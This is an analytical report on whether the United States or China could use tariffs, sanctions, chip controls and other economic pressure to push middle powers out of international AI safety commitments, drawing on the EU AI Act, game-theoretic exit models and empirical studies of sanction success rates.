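# Can great powers coerce middle powers out of international AI safety commitments?

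## The commitments at stake and what it would mean to abandon them

Economic coercion is the threat or use of economic harm by one government to change another's policy. Governments have long used it in disputes over territory, trade and war. It matters for AI because companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI systems, but the damage those systems could do would also reach other countries. Other governments therefore have a reason to agree on safety rules among themselves, and the US or Chinese government may dislike the rules they choose. The question is whether either government could use trade, money or technology to make them drop those rules.

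In this report, the great powers are the United States and China, the two states that lead in frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and can do serious harm to most others. A middle power has substantial economic or diplomatic influence but does not lead in frontier AI. Japan, Britain and Brazil are examples, and the European Union counts as a bloc of middle powers.

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by wealth or military strength, others by how a state behaves in international bodies or describes itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or lawmaking. France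 and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less computing power than the study's cut-off for the frontier. The definition also includes Kenya and Peru. Japan and Kenya would be in very different positions in a trade war, even though they are in the same position relative to the companies that build frontier models.

### A ladder of commitments

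The weakest commitments are summit declarations. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a statement recognising the risks of frontier AI, and later summits have produced their own. These declarations are not legally binding. A signatory endorses some principles and perhaps attends the next meeting.

Governments have also set up institutes that test AI models and compare methods. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of the institutes' international network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government's announcement,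 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Nothing in that announcement points to pressure, but as a member, the United States can steer the network without using tariffs. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

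Cooperation of this kind is still growing. On 12 November 2026, Norway and Britain signed a letter of intent on joint model testing and the oversight of advanced systems. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) describes the letter as nonbinding. The institutes that do this work mostly observe, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings.

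Real duties begin with domestic law, and the EU AI Act of 2024 is the main case. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of human control and help with biological or chemical weapons (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

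Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order corrections. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Act works as a binding international commitment among EU members, but it is not a treaty with countries outside the EU, and the EU can amend it without their consent.

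How much the Act costs American companies outside Europe is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report the view that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra paperwork only for European customers. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice, a detailed rulebook that developers may sign, apply to the model itself. A developer would then have to build separate versions to confine the cost to Europe, which would hardly be worth the expense. If the second view is right, Washington has much more reason to fight the Act.

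Outside Europe, great powers have much less to oppose. Schwab and colleagues searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions, up to 30 July 2026, for provisions on general-purpose AI. They covered four areas: assessing large-scale risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded every provision they found, and also where they searched and found none. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

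Only the EU had binding law in all four areas. Japan and Kenya covered all four without binding law. Chile and Nigeria had only bills, and South Africa had nothing after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April 2026. The EU is also the only one that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require AI providers to assess large-scale risks. The other binding risk-assessment rules apply to internet services in Australia and to courts and distributors of synthetic campaign material in Brazil.

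The study's twenty jurisdictions were chosen rather than sampled, and it excludes defence and national security. It codes what the texts require, not compliance. Its four areas were based partly on the EU Act, so the EU was bound to score well. Even so, the gap is wide enough to support the conclusion that a great power seeking to remove economy-wide legal duties on frontier developers would have two targets among these twenty, the EU and South Korea.

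The next level of commitment is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

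People often call the Council of Europe's AI convention the first binding treaty on AI. It is binding in form, but as of December 2026 too few signatories have ratified it for it to take effect. The convention requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states, followed by a three-month waiting period (Council of Europe, 2024). Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the first, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

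Once in force, the convention would require each party to keep its public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to set up independent oversight. For private companies, a party may apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use, so it would largely not cover the training of frontier models. A great power has little reason to oppose such a text, so the American signature is weak evidence that Washington would tolerate a stricter one.

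Compute monitoring would be stricter. It means tracking advanced AI chips and the data centres that hold them, to check what AI systems companies are training or running. No international agreement requires it, but there is rough agreement on a compute threshold. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with around 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Regulators can use such a threshold to decide which models deserve attention, but not to find out where the chips are. A member of a monitoring agreement would probably have to register chips, report large data centres and admit inspectors.

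The most demanding commitment would be a binding halt to some kinds of AI development. No such agreement exists, though several groups have drafted agreements against building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A member would have to forbid certain training runs on its territory and let others verify that it had done so.

The commitments that would burden a great power most exist only as proposals, and most of those in force demand little of it. The EU's AI Act is the exception, which is why so much of the direct evidence on pressure concerns Europe.

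### How a government can back out

A government defects from a commitment when it leaves, or when it stays in name but dilutes the commitment, fails to enforce it, or signs a side deal that leaves it with no practical effect. A government that never signs has not, strictly speaking, defected. But a coercer may be just as happy with that result, so refusal and delay should be considered alongside defection.

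Refusal is the easiest form of abandonment to see. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though that does not by itself prove that one government pressured the other. Delay is harder to interpret. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These rules cover particular uses of AI, and the EU kept its separate duties on general-purpose models on schedule.

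Dilution changes what a commitment requires while its name stays the same. The same package of amendments took away the Commission's power to extend a code of practice to companies that had not signed it. The Commission reasoned that such codes "have limited legal effect". As a result, Schwab and colleagues point out, the most detailed safety rules for models in their sample bind only the developers who chose to sign.

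A government can also abandon a commitment without changing its text, by not enforcing it. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Understaffing is not defection, but from outside, a regulator that can't open a case looks much like one whose government has promised a foreign government that it won't.

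In a side deal, a government might stay in a monitoring agreement but promise the great power in writing never to inspect its companies. A government can also abandon a commitment openly by withdrawing, which the law often makes easy. A party can leave the Council of Europe's convention at any time without giving a reason, and its withdrawal takes effect after roughly three months.

Foreign pressure is hard to detect in the less visible forms of abandonment. The EU had domestic reasons for its delay, since the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, but the delay would look the same if foreign pressure had also contributed. Threats that succeed quietly never appear in records of imposed sanctions, and this selection effect can make coercion look less successful than it is.

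### The levers

A great power has several ways to make a commitment expensive:

- Tariffs make a country's exports dearer in the great power's market. The American law known as Section 232 allows them on grounds of national security.
- Limits on market access shut out a country's goods or companies through bans, licences or slow inspections.
- Financial sanctions cut people, companies or banks off from the great power's currency and payment systems. Secondary sanctions go further and penalise firms or states of third countries for dealing with the target.
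- Visa bans keep out officials, judges or researchers, and sometimes their families.
- A protector can hint that its security guarantee, its weapons or its intelligence depends on cooperation elsewhere.
- Control over chips lets a government refuse export licences for advanced processors or attach conditions to them.
- Control over AI models lets a government order its companies to cut off foreign users.

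The last two are particular to AI, and they affect even rich countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) observes that Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robotics, is exposed to American export rules because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. In June 2026 an American directive barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, so the company suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the directive.

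Brookings expects that Washington might answer a joint middle-power programme to build AI capacity with conditions on chip licences, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties or Section 232 tariffs. Washington could use the same measures against a safety agreement, though the forecast does not cover one. But the American industry needs lithography machines, memory chips and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings advises against using these supplies as weapons, but American dependence on them gives Washington some reason for restraint. Middle powers could also try pooling the losses of whichever member the great power punishes.

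### What the coercer wants

A great power that wants to stop an agreement altogether only needs to keep enough states from voting for it or ratifying it. That number depends on the voting rules and the entry-into-force threshold.

A great power may instead let the agreement stand if its own companies and officials are exempt. For many treaties this would be a tolerable loss, because the remaining members still have plenty of their own conduct to regulate. But middle powers host no frontier AI developers, so an AI agreement among them that exempted American companies would not cover the strongest American models, and one that exempted Chinese companies would not cover China's. An exemption may therefore do nearly as much damage as defeating the agreement, even if every member stays in.

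A great power may instead want to force other states into its own arrangement and away from rival ones. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. According to the draft, a state cannot combine Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department sent the letter. The likely target is a Chinese-led AI organisation that began in July with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which had also signed Pax Silica. But the draft never names China, and Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover initiatives with no connection to China. Those could include a safety agreement among middle powers.

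## Theory: when a threat should make a state leave an agreement

A government under pressure to leave an agreement has two losses to compare. If it stays, the great power may punish it. If it leaves, it gives up whatever its membership was doing for it, and it may pay a price for walking out. Let *p* be the chance that the great power carries out its threat, *c* the harm that would follow, *v* the value the state loses by its own exit, and *s* the penalty for leaving. The state should leave when

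*p* × *c* > *v* + *s*

The left side is the expected loss from staying, and the right side is the loss from leaving. Putting both in the same units is artificial, since there is no agreed way to value a lower risk of an AI disaster. But the inequality separates four things that a great power, or the other members, can try to change.

Suppose *v* is 2, *s* is 1 and *c* is 10. The state loses 3 by leaving, so it leaves once *p* passes 0.3. If *p* is 0.5, its expected loss from staying is 5, so it leaves even though there is an even chance that nothing would happen to it if it stayed. A government can also defect quietly, by staying in name but never inspecting an American data centre. It may then escape the penalty *s* altogether, in which case it gives way once *p* passes 0.2.

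The model assumes that leaving ends the danger, which is often doubtful. If the great power might still impose the same punishment after the state leaves, with probability *q*, then leaving reduces the state's expected loss from punishment by only (*p* − *q*) × *c*. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.3, leaving reduces that loss by 2 but makes the state give up 3, so it should stay. A great power that keeps returning with new demands therefore makes each of its threats less effective, because giving in protects the state less.

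### Why one exit looks cheap

The value *v* is what a state loses by its own exit, which can be far less than what the whole agreement is worth to it. Safety is a public good, so an agreement that makes a catastrophe less likely benefits everybody, including states that never joined. If an agreement has ten members and each one's participation is worth 2 to every member, the whole agreement is worth 20 to each of them. If only one state leaves, it loses 2 and keeps the other 18, so its government can want the agreement to survive and still leave. If all ten reason this way, each loses 20 to avoid an expected loss of 5 from the threat.

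A great power can exploit this by dealing with members one at a time. If *p* is only 0.2, the expected punishment is 2 and the threat fails on its own. Adding an offer worth slightly more than 1, perhaps a tariff exemption or a chip licence, would then make a member leave. Ten such offers cost the great power a little over 10 and destroy an agreement worth 200 to its members combined. This works because each departing government considers only its own loss of 2, although its exit loses the group 20.

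*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) analyses a similar weakness among companies. In its example, the United States wants companies in a small European country to stop using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm. The equipment is more useful to each company when more of the others use it. A company that gives in considers only its own loss and ignores that its exit makes the equipment less useful to the rest, which gives them less reason to hold out. Compute monitoring could lose members in the same way, since a register of chips is worth much less when half the data centres are outside it. If the first few exits cut *v* from 2 to 1, the remaining members would leave at a *p* of 0.2 instead of 0.3.

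A government bargaining for its whole country does count these knock-on losses, and so, to some extent, does the EU when it bargains for its members. That makes a bloc harder to split. But Clayton and colleagues point to a disadvantage of bargaining as one unit. The companies a great power can hurt often have no control over the policy it wants changed. It may have leverage over carmakers, for example, but want different AI rules. By threatening the government instead, it can use its leverage over one industry to get concessions in another. The paper's model is deliberately simple, with one small country and two sectors, and it doesn't deal with treaties. Still, it suggests that a bloc is more exposed to this kind of threat, even though it is harder to split.

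*v* is large only when the agreement would collapse without the member. If the agreement needed all ten members, any exit would destroy value of 20, so no member should leave over a punishment worth 10. But the great power would then need to coerce only one government into leaving, and it could choose the most exposed.

### Sharing the loss

Members can also reduce the harm to any one of them by sharing it. In the example, the victim faced an expected loss of 5 at *p* = 0.5 and left. Suppose instead that the ten members agree to split one victim's loss equally. Each would lose 1 if the punishment came, so the victim's expected loss falls to 0.5 and it stays. The other nine each take on an expected loss of 0.5, but they also benefit because the victim's continued participation is worth 2 to each of them.

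Pooling doesn't help if the great power punishes all ten members. Each then loses 10 and pays out as much as it receives, so at even odds its expected cost is back to 5. If the great power punishes fewer members, each member's expected cost is half the number punished. With six victims that cost is 3, which makes staying and leaving equally good, so the great power has to threaten at least seven to make leaving the better choice. Punishing seven countries would also cost the great power more in lost exports and more expensive imports than punishing one, so the members may reasonably think the threat less likely to be carried out.

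The arithmetic assumes that money can make up for the harm. Money can roughly make up for lost exports, but ten governments can't replace a security guarantee by each supplying a tenth of it. The arithmetic also assumes that members will pay when the time comes, although each would prefer that the other nine pay instead. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) describes this problem inside NATO. Most allies may privately support a norm against coercion by an ally, but each has reason to hope that another will confront the United States instead.

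### Threats that leave no record

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) sets out the game that most theories of sanctions share. The coercer makes a threat, and the target complies or stands firm. If the target stands firm, the coercer must either impose sanctions or back down. Cutting off trade also hurts the coercer, so a great power's threat is credible only if the great power would rather accept that loss than back down.

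If both governments know what each stands to lose and can split the disputed issue however they like, sanctions should never happen. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions concedes as soon as it is threatened, and a coercer that would rather back down than impose them never makes the threat, so every threat made succeeds. Governments do impose sanctions, though, and theorists give three explanations: one side misjudges the other's resolve, neither can trust the other to keep a bargain, or the issue doesn't allow a compromise.

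This causes the selection effect. States for which *p* × *c* is far above *v* + *s* give in early, perhaps before anyone outside the two governments has heard of the dispute. The states that end up under sanctions are mostly those that care a lot about the issue or thought the great power was bluffing, so anyone who studies only imposed sanctions is studying the hardest targets.

Both governments often have reasons to keep a successful threat quiet. The target doesn't want voters or other states to know that it gave in, and the coercer may want to spare an ally the embarrassment. In the dataset most scholars used, Drezner found that only 5 of 116 cases ended at the threat stage. A later database, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), covers threats as well as sanctions. It has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, and in 567 of them the threat never led to sanctions, according to *How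 Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026).

Drezner tested for the effect in disputes where the US pressed other countries over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, because US procedures in these areas make officials announce their threats. These disputes are closer to AI regulation than sanctions over wars are, since the US is usually demanding that another country change its laws. Across 195 episodes, the US won significant concessions in 67 percent of those that ended before it imposed sanctions, and in 42 percent of those where it imposed them. The same comparison in a broader sample of TIES cases gives a much narrower gap, about 39 against 33 percent.

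Drezner notes that a target may hold back from the start because it expects sanctions. Even a complete list of threats would therefore miss a government that decides not to propose compute monitoring because it can guess how Washington or Beijing would react. Missing such cases makes coercion look less effective than it is, but there is also a bias in the other direction, since great powers presumably don't make threats they expect to fail.

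Company records can reveal some of this secret pressure. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) describes using language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for pressure that executives discuss, including threats that no government has yet carried out. Western companies mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. The method is better at detecting pressure on firms than at detecting a private warning from one minister to another.

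None of this proves that governments reason as the exit model assumes. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested a closely related game in which the coercer doesn't know whether its target is weak or tough. A weak target sometimes holds out, hoping to pass for a tough one, and the coercer sometimes has to impose sanctions to discourage such bluffing. If governments play this game, threats should work better when the issue matters more to the coercer, because the target should then take them more seriously.

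Morgan and Kobayashi found the opposite in the 625 threats they took from TIES, where threats over security, which they treated as the issue coercers care about most, succeeded less often than others. The game also implies that coercers should be less likely to impose sanctions that would hurt the target badly, since a target that holds out against such a threat is probably tough. In the data, coercers were somewhat more likely to impose those sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi tested six predictions and found essentially no support for the theory.

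Their measures were blunt. They counted an issue as important to the coercer only if it concerned military action, territory or arms supplies. Targets also tend to care a great deal about territory and war, which could explain why those threats failed. The test is therefore evidence against treating *p* as something both sides calculate carefully, but it doesn't refute the basic idea that governments weigh costs.

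Morgan and Kobayashi's own explanation bears on *c*. When trade stops, companies look for new suppliers and customers, or they close. Most of the harm comes from this adjustment, which happens once and fairly quickly. Afterwards, lifting the sanctions brings little relief, so the sanctioned state has little reason to concede. If they are right, an agreement is in most danger just before a punishment and in the first months after it, and help from other members would be most useful then.

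### Allies and adversaries

Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), argues that states resist pressure from adversaries more than pressure from allies. A government that gives in to an adversary loses on the issue itself and enters the next dispute with a weaker position and a reputation for yielding. It expects fewer disputes with an ally, so it can concede without worrying as much about later ones.

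In the exit model, the harm that conceding does to the state's position in later disputes adds to its loss from leaving. If that harm is worth 3, the loss in the earlier example rises from 3 to 6, and the state stays in the agreement until *p* passes 0.6. An ally for which this harm is close to zero still leaves once *p* passes 0.3.

A coercer is quicker to threaten adversaries than allies, because hurting adversaries has some appeal even if they don't concede. It hesitates to threaten allies unless the punishment would hurt them much more than itself. Drezner therefore expects allies to threaten each other rarely, but to win large concessions when they do. He expects threats between adversaries to be common and to produce modest concessions, which would be only minor where the two sides would suffer about equally.

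He opens with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions cost it roughly half its pre-war national product, but it still didn't withdraw. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it from building new settlements in the occupied territories. Yitzhak Shamir's government refused and lost the 1992 election, partly because of that refusal, according to American and Israeli accounts. The next government agreed to a freeze. The two cases differ in so many ways that they illustrate the argument more than they support it. But it matters for democratic middle powers that the concession came from a new government, after pressure on the old one had failed.

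The data Morgan and Kobayashi used support only half of the theory. As a control, they included a measure of how similar two states' alliances were. Governments threatened states with similar alliances less often, as Drezner would expect. But threats against such states were no more likely to succeed, and sanctions imposed on them were less likely to. The result for sanctions could be another selection effect, if the allies willing to concede had done so before sanctions were imposed. The result for threats is harder to explain away, although shared alliances are only a rough guide to whether two governments expect to quarrel.

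If Drezner is right, Washington should find it easier than Beijing to coerce Japan, Britain and the EU, but only while they expect few conflicts with the United States. Denmark may already expect more. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the United States would get Greenland, which belongs to the Danish kingdom, "one way or the other". That year Denmark committed 42 billion kroner, about $6 billion, to defence in the Arctic and North Atlantic, which Adl and Williams interpret as a response to American pressure. By Drezner's reasoning, a government that expects more demands of this kind should also be harder to coerce on other matters, including AI.

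Adl and Williams also modeled the Greenland dispute as a game in which the United States can offer partnership or apply pressure, and Denmark can accept or resist. If Denmark accepts under pressure, the United States gets 3 and Denmark gets 1. If it resists, both get 0. Pressure is the better choice for the United States whatever Denmark does, and Denmark prefers 1 to 0, so coercion works in this game. This result depends on the payoffs they chose. If they had given Denmark 2 for resisting, the game would have ended in deadlock.

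Eight AI models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9 percent of the usable games, and only three models produced that outcome. All eight models became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination returned aggression to about its usual level.

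The simulation is weak evidence about governments, and it can't show how likely a real ally is to give in over territory or an AI agreement. The results changed a good deal with the wording of the prompt, and a model playing Denmark doesn't have to face Danish voters or pay for a trade war. Adl and Williams ran out of budget before completing the design, and they present the work as a benchmark of how language models behave in geopolitical scenarios.

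### Where the harm comes from

So far *c* has been a number picked for an example. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) offers a way to estimate it. In the paper's model, a great power controls some inputs that foreign companies need, such as components or payment services. A company can accept the great power's demands and keep buying these inputs, or refuse and do without them. The great power can demand concessions worth up to the difference in value between these two options. If it demands more, the company does better by refusing. The same limit applies to governments, and it is another form of the exit model's inequality.

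How much a country loses by refusing depends on how much of the supply the great power controls, and the relationship is far from proportional. Suppose the great power withholds a share *ω* of the foreign supply of some input. Clayton and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper shows that the effective price of the foreign supply is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *ω*))<sup>1/(*σ* − 1)</sup>

where *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one country's product with another's. They set *σ* at 6 for goods and non-financial services, which are fairly easy to replace, and at 1.76 for financial services, which are not. With those values the formula gives the following multiples:

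| Share withheld | Goods and non-financial services | Financial services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 12 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 21 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 52 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 428 |

The country's total loss is much smaller than these multiples suggest, because it can switch to domestic suppliers and because most economies spend little on foreign finance. But the price rises much faster when the great power already controls nearly everything, because the target has only the last few independent suppliers to fall back on. Going from 50 to 60 percent control of finance adds about a third to the price, whereas going from 85 to 95 percent multiplies it by more than four.

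A small amount of diversification can therefore do a lot to protect a country from pressure. Clayton and colleagues think a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if it gets a tenth of its financial services from elsewhere, even though it would still be heavily dependent by ordinary measures. Russia, for example, began building its own payment systems after the sanctions of 2014. They estimate that the financial power of the United States and its partners over Russia had roughly halved by 2021, and think this partly explains why the financial sanctions of 2022 had less effect than many expected. Because the estimate comes from their own formula, it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

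The model also suggests that American power rests heavily on finance and Chinese power almost entirely on manufacturing. But the highest estimates for finance, often above 80 or 90 percent of a country's foreign supply, are for the United States acting with partners that include the euro area, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea. These partners are the middle powers most likely to join a demanding AI agreement. If Washington were threatening them, it could hardly count on their banks to help, so the relevant figure would be the smaller share that the United States controls alone.

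Advanced chips look like a case of near-total control, and Clayton and colleagues name them as a typical strategic input. However, their calculations use broad sectors, so they don't measure how much power a single product gives. The model also assumes that a small country, once it has had time to adjust, can buy as much as it wants from the remaining suppliers at the going price. That is reasonable for car parts but probably not for AI processors, because a rival maker with a tenth of the market may have no spare capacity, particularly if several countries lose their American supply together. A second source of chips would therefore help less, and later, than the formula implies. For most other products, the target is less vulnerable. "Most threats are not powerful, and most industries are not strategic," Clayton and colleagues write, because the great power controls too little of the supply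 or the target can find substitutes.

Self-protection is wasteful when every country does it alone. A payment system, for instance, becomes more useful as more banks join it. A country that builds its own is somewhat safer from pressure but makes the shared system a little worse for everyone else, which gives others a reason to leave. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely and relies on an inferior domestic system. All of them would have been better off if no great power had used coercion and no country had needed to guard against it. The waste comes from each government ignoring the harm it does to the others, so middle powers should lose less by building one alternative together than by each building its own. The paper doesn't model AI, but the logic seems to carry over to data centres and perhaps to AI models, which are also cheaper to run at scale.

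A great power also loses from this fragmentation, because its leverage depends on other countries continuing to use what it controls. Clayton and colleagues show that it can gain by binding itself to rules that limit its threats, because other countries then see less need to protect themselves. This gives Washington and Beijing a reason not to use every threat they have. But the benefit arrives slowly, and a government determined to stop an AI agreement this year may accept a long-run loss of influence to do so.

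## Statistics: how often sanctions and threats succeed

Published success rates for economic sanctions range from about 4 percent to 56 percent. Most of the difference comes from what researchers count as a sanction, a success and a finished case, so it helps to know the definitions behind a rate before applying it to an AI agreement.

### Sanctions that governments imposed

Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) review the largest collection of sanctions cases, the Global Sanctions Database, in *Economic Sanctions*. It has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, each a decision by one or more governments, or by a body such as the UN, to restrict economic dealings with another country. In most years the United States accounts for almost half of the cases in force. The EU, the next most frequent user, accounts for about a tenth of the cases. In 2023 the United States had sanctions on 113 countries,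 compared with 47 for China.

When a case ends, the coders record it as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement or a failure. They rely on public documents and on announcements by the government that imposed the sanctions. That government has a reason to claim success, and its aims may have changed after ten or twenty years. The coding also can't show whether the target would have changed course without the sanctions. The New York Times (2022) reported that sanctions completely achieved 35 percent of their objectives, and two of the economists behind the database, Yoto Yotov and Constantinos Syropoulos, warned that such figures involve some subjectivity.

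The success rate depends heavily on whether cases still in force are counted. The most common aim is to defend human rights, which governments cited in 455 cases. About 40 percent of these ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure. The other 40 percent are still in force. So the success rate is 40 percent of all cases, but about two thirds of finished ones. The final rate for all 455 cases will be 40 percent if none of the remaining sanctions work, and about two thirds if they work as often as the finished ones did. The higher rate is probably too optimistic, since the targets most willing to concede tend to do so early.

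Some sanctions may not be meant to end. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, points out that few people expect the United States to lift its restrictions on China's access to chip-making technology, whatever China does. Calling such restrictions a success or a failure makes little sense, because they are meant to deny China the technology rather than win a concession.

A demand to leave an AI agreement would fall under changing a specific policy, which is the stated aim in 305 sanctions cases. These cases have the highest failure rate of any aim that Felbermayr and colleagues class as non-security. This may be partly because they tend to be older. Over 60 percent of sanctions in the 1950s had this aim, but under 10 percent did by the 2020s. The cases have therefore had more time to end, and coders can't record a failure until a case ends. Many newer human-rights sanctions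 may also fail, but they are still counted as ongoing.

Age probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Felbermayr and colleagues describe a study by Caetano and colleagues (2023), which used the same database but modelled how long each case lasted before the target complied or the sender gave up. That study also found that targets were less likely to comply when the sender wanted a policy change.

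### The dispute between Hufbauer and Pape

The older and better-known estimate, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, is that sanctions work about a third of the time. They counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. A later edition of their study, with cases up to 2006, gave about the same rate.

The political scientist Robert Pape disputed this figure in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he accepted only five of the 40 successes, or about 4 percent of all 115 cases. He thought direct or indirect military force had decided 18 of the others, and that in eight more the target had never made the concession. Another six were trade disputes, which he didn't consider sanctions. Elliott defended the original study, and the debate continued in the journal *International Security* with *Why Economic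 Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

The two sides disagreed about how much credit sanctions deserve when the sender also uses force, how much the target has to concede, and whether to count trade disputes. The question of force affects Pape's result most, but it matters little for AI agreements, because the United States is very unlikely to invade Japan over data centre inspections. His exclusion of trade disputes is a bigger problem, because a threat of tariffs over another country's technology rules closely resembles a trade dispute. His count therefore leaves out some of the most similar cases, which makes his 4 percent figure a poor guide to how a middle power would respond.

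### Threats as well as sanctions

The Global Sanctions Database covers only sanctions that governments imposed, while TIES also covers threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes how researchers built TIES by searching newspapers and news archives for cases in which a government demanded a change of policy and threatened or imposed sanctions. If the news didn't mention a threat again for a year, they treated the case as over.

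Of the 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions. In 388 cases the dispute was still going on or the coders couldn't determine the outcome. The success rate depends on how one treats these cases and on what counts as success:

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
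| The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| Coders judged that the sender did better than the target | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Felbermayr and colleagues, citing an earlier version of TIES, write that targets change their policies in over half of cases when threats are included. In the current version, only the most generous figure in the table is above half.

Counting settlements as successes usually overstates how well coercion works, because the coercer also has to give something up. Counting them is more reasonable for AI agreements, since a settlement that exempted American companies might give the US government everything it wanted.

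By the same broad definition, 262 of the 576 successes came before any sanctions and 314 came afterwards. The success rate was 46 percent in cases that never went beyond a threat and 37 percent in cases that led to sanctions. The selection effect would explain the gap.

The 46 percent figure leaves out the many threats that led to sanctions, so it isn't the success rate for all threats. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 75 percent of all TIES cases, or roughly 1,050, include a threat. Only a quarter of those threats won a concession or settlement before sanctions began. A government that has just received a threat doesn't know whether sanctions will follow, so a quarter is the better estimate of how often targets give way at that point. For the dispute as a whole, the rates in the table are more useful.

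### What makes pressure work

Studies of sanctions often contradict each other. Some find that allies give in more often than other targets, some find that they give in less often, and some find no difference. One reason is that each study usually relies on one statistical model with its own control variables. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) took 18 factors from earlier research and ran a regression for each of the 262,143 possible combinations. They used the first version of TIES, with 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, and analysed threats and imposed sanctions both together and separately.

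Two factors predicted success at both stages, almost regardless of which other variables were in the statistical model. One was a major or severe cost to the target, as the exit model would predict. The other was an international institution's involvement on the coercer's side.

A great power trying to break up an agreement would rarely have an international institution behind it, especially if many of the institution's members had just signed. In TIES cases with a known outcome, targets gave in to 51 percent of multilateral efforts but only 31 percent of unilateral ones. Institutional backing may explain part of that gap, since Bapat and colleagues found that the number of countries making a threat had no consistent effect on its own. The gap may also arise partly because states prefer to join efforts that already look likely to succeed. Under either explanation, a success rate that includes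 UN sanctions probably overstates how often a great power acting alone would succeed.

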